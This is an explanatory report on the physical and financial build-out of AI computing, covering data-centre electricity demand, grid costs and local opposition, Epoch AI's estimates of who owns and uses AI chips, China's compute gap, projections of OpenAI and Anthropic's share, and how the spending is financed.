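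A lack of electricity seems to hold back more new sites than anything else. An earlier IEA analysis found that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. The agency has since scaled back its fastest near-term growth scenario because of physical limits on building. Shortages of memory and processors matter more for sites that already have power. Chip rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, but this does not show which shortage is worse, because either one would leave fewer working chips to rent.

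### How much electricity OpenAI's chips need

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over time in units of electrical power. The figure was about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 fleet at 1.743 million H100-equivalents, which gives the power behind each one:

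1.9 billion watts ÷ 1.743 million = about 1,090 watts, or 1.1 kilowatts

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. Epoch AI's 90% range for the fleet is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, so the true figure could be from 0.9 to 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI also based its estimate partly on OpenAI's power figures, so the result depends on which chips it assumed OpenAI was using.

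The same division gives about 1.9 kilowatts for 2023, though this is rough because the 0.2 GW figure is rounded. Over two years, OpenAI got about 17 times as much computing from 9.5 times as much power, mainly because newer chips do more work per watt.

A year has 8,760 hours, so the 2025 fleet running at full power all year would use:

1.9 GW × 8,760 hours = 16,644 gigawatt-hours, or about 16.6 terawatt-hours (TWh)

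OpenAI's capacity reached 1.9 GW only at the end of 2025. Running at that level for a full year would use 16.6 TWh, roughly as much electricity as Croatia, a country of just under four million people, uses in a year. Epoch AI compares 1.9 GW with the demand of 1.5 million average American homes, about as many as there are in the city of Los Angeles. Real consumption is lower because machines stand idle, break down or run below their maximum. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily from 0.6 GW during 2025, it could have used at most about 11 TWh that year.

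At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what American factories pay, OpenAI's 11 TWh of electricity would cost about $0.9 billion. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Electricity therefore made up about 5% of OpenAI's compute costs in 2025. Even if the price of power doubled, leaving the chips idle would cost far more than the extra electricity, so AI companies can outbid most other customers for power.

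### What all data centres use, and what they might use by 2030

Spencer and Singh estimate that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That total includes services such as email and video streaming. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

Those two growth rates set an upper limit on AI sites' share of data-centre electricity use. Total consumption rose by about 70 TWh in the year. If use at AI sites grew by 50%, a third of their 2025 use was new. Unless other data centres used less than before, that third was at most about 70 TWh, so AI sites used at most about 210 TWh, or 44% of the total. The limit applies only to buildings designed for AI, and some AI work runs in ordinary data centres.

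| | Recent share of electricity | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World (IEA) | 1.5% | about 3% |
| United States (Berkeley Lab) | about 4.5% | 11.8%, range 9.5–15.3% |
| United States (EPRI) | 4–5% | 9–17% |

The American figures come from two research bodies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) adds up the electricity that planned shipments of computer equipment would use. The current share comes from Marshall (2026), *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, starts from sites that companies are running, building or planning in each state. The two methods give similar ranges, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on companies carrying out their plans.

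Figures for recent years are estimates, because nobody collects meter readings from every data centre, and forecasts are even less certain. EPRI's range for 2030 is 60% higher than its previous one. Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied computing and energy, warns in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* that analysts tend to overestimate how much electricity information technology will need. The energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to Spencer and Singh, which gives his warning some support. But they also found that newer uses, including agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh in 2030 implies that total consumption will grow by about 14% a year, a little more slowly than in 2025.

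Data centres strain electricity supplies most in a few places. *The IEA Weighs in* notes that they account for less than 10% of the expected growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Marshall reports that in the United States they account for more than 40% of the growth expected over five years. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* lists Arizona, Indiana, Iowa and Nevada among the states where data centres could use more than 20% of all electricity by the end of the decade.

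### Gas turbines, air and water

Some companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. About a third of the data centres planned in the United States would do so, mostly with natural gas, according to research by the firm Cleanview cited by E&E News.

A site that relies on its own power station has no other supply when a turbine fails or needs repair, and its demand can jump suddenly. Spencer and Singh calculate that it therefore needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW site. With a five-year wait for turbines, building a power station may be no faster than getting a grid connection. *The IEA Weighs in* puts proposals for on-site power at 70 GW, with only 5.6 GW under construction. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030.

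Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. These gases affect people living near the site, even though the customers may be anywhere in the world. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county granted an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025, despite objections from nearby residents. The effect on the climate is easier to estimate. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises Spencer and Singh's report, emissions linked to data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or around 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

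Water use depends on the cooling system. Evaporating water removes heat cheaply but requires a constant supply. A closed system recirculates the same liquid but often needs more electricity for fans and chillers. Once the cooling system at its planned PORTS-Pike site in southern Ohio has been filled, OpenAI expects the site to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. It has promised to publish the expected amount when the design is final, so residents cannot yet check the comparison.

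### Who pays for the grid

A large new customer can raise or lower everyone else's electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power stations and lines, and recovers the money by charging the same price for every kilowatt-hour of the 10 TWh it sells annually. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,000, excluding fuel. The operators of several data centres then ask for another 5 TWh a year.

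| What happens | Utility's yearly cost | Electricity sold | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $1.0bn | 10 TWh | $1,000 |
| The grid has spare capacity and needs few upgrades | $1.2bn | 15 TWh | $800 |
| The utility has to build a lot | $1.8bn | 15 TWh | $1,200 |
| The utility builds a lot, then the data centres cancel | $1.8bn | 10 TWh | $1,800 |

If regulators make the data centres pay the whole $0.8 billion of new costs, the household's bill goes back to $1,000. It falls below that if the data centres also help pay for the existing grid.

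According to the IEA, steady demand can lower electricity prices where there is spare capacity, because it uses power stations and lines more efficiently. Where supply is tight, new demand requires new investment. Data centres make that investment riskier because their operators often request a bigger connection than they need at first and increase their use slowly, so a utility may build for demand that comes late or never.

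American evidence on whether growing demand raises electricity prices is mixed. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 the states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises. But in the same period, the market that serves all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia, began to run short of capacity. The price it pays power stations for promising to be available rose about ninefold in its July 2024 auction, and the market's independent monitor attributed more than 60% of the total cost to data centres. Most of the AI building boom came after 2024, so the earlier pattern is a weak guide to prices once a region has used up its spare capacity.

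### What developers offer in return

Developers reply that they will cover the costs of powering their data centres. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask for power rates that cover the full cost of the generation, lines and upgrades its AI data centres need, and OpenAI made a similar pledge (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, Stargate, its data-centre programme with partners such as Oracle, is paying for a new battery for a site in Michigan, and a partner plans to build enough generation and storage to supply most of the power for a site in Texas.

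OpenAI went further on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, lists the main promises:

- OpenAI will pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres require.
- It will give financial assurances that protect other customers if a project is late or cancelled.
- Its sites will use less power when demand on the grid is unusually high.
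- It will stop signing general non-disclosure agreements with local officials, and keep secret only such things as security details and trade secrets.
- It will publish building plans, noise projections and expected jobs before construction, and report on progress every year.

OpenAI will also publish how much water and power its sites use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. It wants lawmakers to make some of these practices compulsory for the whole industry. OpenAI says it was already preparing the pledges before the vote (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*).

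In the utility example, paying for upgrades deals with the $1,200 bill, and financial assurances deal with the $1,800 one. Neither deals with a general rise in the market price of power. If a data centre buys electricity from existing power stations in a tight market, it can pay its own bill in full and still push up the price for everyone else. Building new generation, as in the Texas project, and using less power at peak times both help with this.

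The bigger limit is that the pledge covers only future American campuses that OpenAI owns and operates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, so most of its present computing falls outside the pledge unless its landlords make similar ones. Google pledged on the same day to cover the electricity costs of a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming, and Anthropic made a comparable commitment in February.

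Jobs are the other main thing developers offer. OpenAI forecasts that its own PORTS-Pike project will create 35,000 construction jobs by 2032 and 2,500 long-term ones, so 14 of every 15 jobs would end when construction does. States often give up tax revenue to attract such projects. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a calculation by the research group Good Jobs First that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion.

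### Towns and voters that refuse

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. These figures come from Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, and are cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). They include delayed projects that companies may still build, so $130 billion overstates what developers have permanently lost.

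The movement grew quickly. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local votes for the year, in four states. One had already taken place in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which has a Stargate site, and 66% of voters there chose to require a public vote before the city creates large tax districts of the kind that help finance big developments. By June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), lawmakers in more than ten states had introduced bills on data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were pushing for a temporary national ban on construction. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that candidates from both parties had begun to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted.

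On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Ballotpedia and results gathered by CNBC. Ohio had 21 of the measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also reports support for restrictions in ten states, and lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns.

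Some of the measures are bans, such as the one Edgewater, Florida, wrote into its city charter, but others only add a review or a public vote. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so a 40 to 1 result exaggerates how one-sided national opinion is. Opposition is still broad. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

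Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, recalled their mayor and two city commissioners for supporting a Meta data centre of up to 1.4 GW, which could draw as much power as 1.1 million homes. Critics of data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many sites, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Other issues surely mattered in those races too.

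Texas will be the largest test of state restrictions on data centres. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on them until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass those laws ends in mid-2027. Her defeated opponent, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data-centre permits. One Texas site under construction, Nexus Hubbard, is meant to reach 6.4 GW, more than three times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, and most of it is for Anthropic. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, though a restriction may only add conditions or costs.

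Efforts to block or restrict data centres do not always succeed. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a data-centre ordinance that residents wanted to put to a vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same ordinance again at its next meeting. A developer turned away by one town can also try another town, state or country, though each move takes time.

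### Who gains when power and chips are scarce

Long waits favour companies that can pay years in advance. Technology firms signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to Spencer and Singh. By the end of that year, data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier, although the first of these will not run until about 2030. A start-up that may not survive until then can hardly sign such a contract, so it has to rent capacity from a company that did, at the market price at the time. Chinese developers also face American export rules on advanced chips.

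Scarcity also strengthens the companies that make the equipment. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' profit margins on power transformers had risen fourfold as demand outgrew supply. High prices should eventually attract new factories, and Power Magazine reports that companies have announced nearly $1.8 billion of investment in North America. But *The IEA Weighs in* reports that makers of transformers, turbines and memory are cautious about expanding. They may fear that AI spending will collapse before a new factory has paid for itself, and in the meantime the shortage keeps their prices high.

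Utilities and towns have the most leverage over a developer when it already has everything else it needs. Before a company commits to a site, it can play towns and states against one another for tax breaks. Once it has bought the chips and put up the building, delay is very expensive. If it has $6 billion of servers that last six years, it loses about $1 billion of their value for each year they sit without power, far more than a local substation or publishing its water use would cost. The utility can then ask for deposits, guaranteed payments or the right to cut the supply at busy times, and the town can ask for quieter equipment or a share of the revenue if it has not yet granted its permits.

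## Who owns the computing power and who uses it

Often one company owns the chips in a data centre and another uses them. Amazon built Project Rainier, a data-centre campus in Indiana, for Anthropic, and by the end of 2025 it had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips there. Amazon rents the chips to Anthropic, which decides whether to use them to train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' requests.

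These roles can fall to different companies, as some cases from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) show:

| Chips | Owner | Who decides what runs on them |
|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier in Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Microsoft servers that sell access to OpenAI's models | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Google servers that run Gemini | Google | Google |
| Colossus 1 in Memphis, since May 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic |

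Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for ownership and use. It lists a rented chip under the cloud company in the ownership data and under the developer renting it in the usage data. Microsoft uses its own servers to sell models that OpenAI trained, but OpenAI probably can't take over those servers for research.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Chip makers don't publish how many chips each customer buys, so Epoch AI uses their revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides the chips among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips, which account for more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers.

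Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft alone accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres made up about 88% of total revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was between 21% and 22%. Epoch AI compared such shares with the buyers' capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was buying more AI equipment. This adjustment is reasonable but still a judgement.

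Epoch AI adds different chips together by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind of calculation common in AI. On this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. Peak speed leaves out memory and software, which also affect how well a chip runs agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore run very different numbers of agents.

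Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "owner" loosely. It lists some data centres under a single technology company even though outside investors own part of them, because the dataset is meant to track control of computing power rather than financial assets.

Most of the estimates come with a 90% range. Epoch AI's computer model calculates the result many times, each time with a new set of plausible values for the unknowns, such as the number of chips Nvidia sold or Meta's share of them. The middle result is the headline estimate, and the range leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. A range can be too narrow if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

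It can be clear which of two companies has more chips even when the estimated ranges for them overlap. Suppose Nvidia sold between 10 million and 16 million chips, and company A is known to have bought 20% of them and company B 15%. A has between 2 million and 3.2 million chips, and B has between 1.5 million and 2.4 million. These ranges overlap, but A has more chips than B whatever Nvidia's total was, because it bought a larger share.

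### Five companies own most of the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's April 2026 newsletter gave lower figures, about two-thirds and 60%. Their share is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but it rose modestly in both sets of figures.

Google owned the most AI computing power, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to TPUs, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The TPUs alone would have made Google one of the largest owners. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had roughly 35% of the world total.

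The ownership data stop in December 2025 because Epoch AI had not finished its figures for early 2026 when it calculated the 71%. Evidence on how the hyperscalers' share has changed since then is mixed. The hyperscalers have greatly increased their capex, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU compute in one quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Anthropic also planned to buy many TPUs for itself, which would tend to lower the hyperscalers' share.

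The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have become about 40 million by the end of July 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, separately reports that just over 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, some 27% of the world's compute, which implies a similar total of 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, so the two totals may agree partly by luck.

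### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. Their share had fallen over time, and each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than all of them combined. This estimate of their share excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald and Fist, two researchers cited by Epoch AI, estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Even if all 100,000 had been H100s, they would have added only half a percentage point to the Chinese share.

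Customs records give a higher figure. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data show where most of them go next. By this measure, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

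The 5% figure covers computing power owned by Chinese companies, while the 10% figure covers computing power located in China. The customs data also run further into 2026. These differences may not fully explain why one figure is twice the other. By either figure, China has a small share for the world's second-largest economy.

The gap is also visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They worked in several steps:

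1. They looked for buildings with dense cooling equipment, which powerful AI chips need, and found four.
2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computer equipment.
3. They checked which buildings were running. One image showed vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured smears where fans were turning. Three buildings seemed to be in use.
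4. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out what was probably inside, assuming that chips start work four months after their sale. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the Horinger site had the equivalent of roughly 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

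Horinger's chips also need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the working equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice what OpenAI's fleet needs per H100-equivalent. China has plenty of energy, so it can partly make up for less efficient chips by using more power, but it still has to make enough chips. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.8 million a year earlier.

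Total production of computing power is a better measure of the gap between the United States and China than a comparison of two sites, because China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. By that measure, the United States is even further ahead. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling in ten times the usable memory that Huawei can get domestically in 2028 would raise its production to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

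Imports could raise China's share of computing power much sooner than Huawei's chip production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in one year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would add about three times as much compute as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

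### How much the leading developers use

OpenAI has published figures for the electrical power behind its compute, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate how many chips OpenAI has. It assumes that the chips a developer adds in a year match the mix Nvidia sold that year. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and an older 1,000-watt chip, the newer chips would need 60% of the total power. If a developer added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to the newer chips and 40 to the older ones. It then converts the chips of each type into H100-equivalents.

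This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for the year, which was enough to rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the prices of the time. OpenAI's figure is one of the more trustworthy because the two estimates are close and come from different data.

OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 GW in a memo to its own investors, and the estimate may be biased because the companies are rivals. That estimate is about 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its compute late in the year, or paid less for it because it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. Project Rainier and a second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, probably gave Anthropic between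 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many more elsewhere.

Google DeepMind's figure depends on how Google divides its chips. Epoch AI estimated that 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were up and running, which makes 3.4 million. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, an average of 46%:

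3.4 million × 46% = about 1.6 million

Those two percentages are mostly guesswork. So is Meta's figure, because Meta's chips are shared between its AI research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the systems that choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI attributed about half of the chips to the division, and described the range around that share as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". The computing power used by SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, is much easier to measure, since the division mostly uses two data centres that SpaceX has described in its filings.

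| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
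| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's data centres |

These are Epoch AI's launch figures. Its documentation gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000 for SpaceX. All five figures measure the compute a developer could use, including idle chips.

OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than DeepMind, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. Epoch AI is much more confident that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025, although the estimated ranges for the two companies overlap. Counting the Microsoft servers that run OpenAI's models could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total.

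A million H100-equivalents is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The user of a chip, rather than its owner, usually makes this kind of decision.

### The five developers' share of the world total

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips go into use three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running worldwide, and the five developers used 38% of them.

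The delay makes a large difference because chip sales are growing so fast. With a delay of six months, only 12 million chips would have been in operation. A longer delay also means fewer working chips at Google and Meta, and using the six-month end of Epoch AI's assumptions for both companies reduces the developers' total from 6.1 million to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the chips in operation. With no delay, the same calculation gives 7.1 million out of 20 million, or 36%. CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, so the lower shares are perhaps more likely.

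The ranges for the five developers matter just as much. Their total would be 4.3 million, or 27% of 16 million, if all five estimates were at the bottom of their ranges, and 8.8 million, or 55%, if all five were at the top. Either extreme is unlikely, because some of the errors should cancel out. The five developers probably used somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute.

The rest of the compute had many other uses. Google and Meta use large AI models to recommend content and adverts. Smaller companies train language models or run open-weight ones, and others use AI chips for video, biology or robotics. Frontier developers could get much of this compute by outbidding its current users, but gaining compute this way would be harder if they already had most of the world's chips.

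The December 2025 ranking is also a year old. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 but was renting roughly 280,000 of them to Anthropic. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour for an H100-equivalent in 2024. At those prices, $40 billion a year would rent between 1.8 million and 3 million H100-equivalents, so Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI's December 2025 level. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

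### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's projection rounds this up to 20%. With their compute quadrupling every year and the world total tripling, their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles after about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)) and passes 80% in the fifth year.

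The two developers would need an even larger share of the new chips. In each year of the projection, they add three times the compute they had at the start of that year, while the world adds twice what it had. Their share of the new chips is therefore 1.5 times their share of all compute at the start of the year. In the first year, they start with 20% of all compute and take 30% of the new chips.

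| Year | Share of the year's new compute | Share of all compute at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 95% | 84% |
| 6 | 126% | impossible |

By the fifth year, nearly every new AI chip in the world would have to go to OpenAI or Anthropic, including the chips that Google, Meta and Chinese companies now buy for themselves. Google would be unlikely to agree to this while it was still using Gemini to compete with them. In practice, the two developers' growth would slow well before the sixth year.

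The dates depend heavily on how fast the world total grows. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, its average since 2022, the developers' share would take 3.6 years to double and would reach only 52% after five. But quarterly sales of new compute have grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the world total grew at that rate, the two developers would need slightly more than all of the new chips by the third year. Their own growth may also slow. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

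Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese financial news item. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. The newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity could outperform everything already installed. In Epoch AI's projection, the two developers pass 50% in early 2029, only about a year later. Both forecasts assume that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying, and OpenAI's slow fundraising in the autumn is a reason to doubt that.

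Once the two developers had most of the chips, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry quadrupled its output every year. Even if computing power per dollar kept rising 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach roughly $29 trillion in 2030, a quarter of the world's current annual economic output. If chips improved so much faster that spending only had to double each year, it would still reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $16 trillion in 2031.

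This could become affordable if chip designers found much larger yearly gains in computing power per dollar, though factories would still have to make far more chips and memory, and utilities would have to power them. It could also become affordable if AI made the whole economy grow so fast that even these sums were a manageable share of it.

Without such a change, the growth of compute would slow but not stop. If the world has 100 units of compute and its factories add another 100 every year, the total doubles in the first year, grows by 50% in the second and by 33% in the third. Epoch AI points out that developers could also keep improving their models with the compute they already had. A developer would not necessarily fall behind if its rivals had also stopped growing.

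## How the spending is financed and who depends on whom

OpenAI and Anthropic can take a growing share of the world's chips only while they can pay for them. Neither company's current sales would cover the compute it plans to buy by 2030. The rest of the money has to come from investors, lenders and compute suppliers, many of which now depend on one another.

### Where the money comes from

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their construction with profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services, according to the US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November (summarised in Chinese in Yicai's *美联储重磅报告*, 2026). Those profits no longer cover all of the construction. In June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI construction (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

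Much of the new money comes from bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, over five times as much as in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31% of new debt issued by financially sound companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6%. Bondholders receive fixed interest and gain nothing extra if AI succeeds, so they care mainly about whether the borrower survives.

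Private credit is lending by investment funds and similar firms outside the public bond market. Some of it goes to special-purpose companies, which exist only to own a particular site. Suppose a technology company wants a $10 billion data centre. It sets up a new company with an investment fund, and together they put in $2 billion. The new company borrows the other $8 billion at 7% and pays the $560 million annual interest out of the rent it receives from the technology company. The debt can stay off the technology company's own accounts. If the technology company wants the right to leave after four years, lenders may ask it to guarantee the site's value at that point. It then carries much of the debt's risk without reporting the debt. Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas follow this general pattern.

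The Fed found that GPU makers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller firms use as security for loans. If a maker guarantees that $1 billion of chips will be worth $400 million in three years and they sell for $150 million, the maker has to pay the $250 million difference.

The Fed found that seven technology companies have $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not count as debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same number of companies had just over $800 billion of ordinary debt in mid-2026. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in the technology firms, developers, special-purpose companies, private-credit funds and utilities involved. Some of these borrowers have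 large incomes from other businesses, so this figure is not a forecast of losses.

Companies also raise money by selling shares, and they never have to repay it. Nolan's *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share for its stock-market listing while AI shares were falling. Buyers then paid $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At that price, the 801 million shares Anthropic planned to sell would bring in $66.5 billion.

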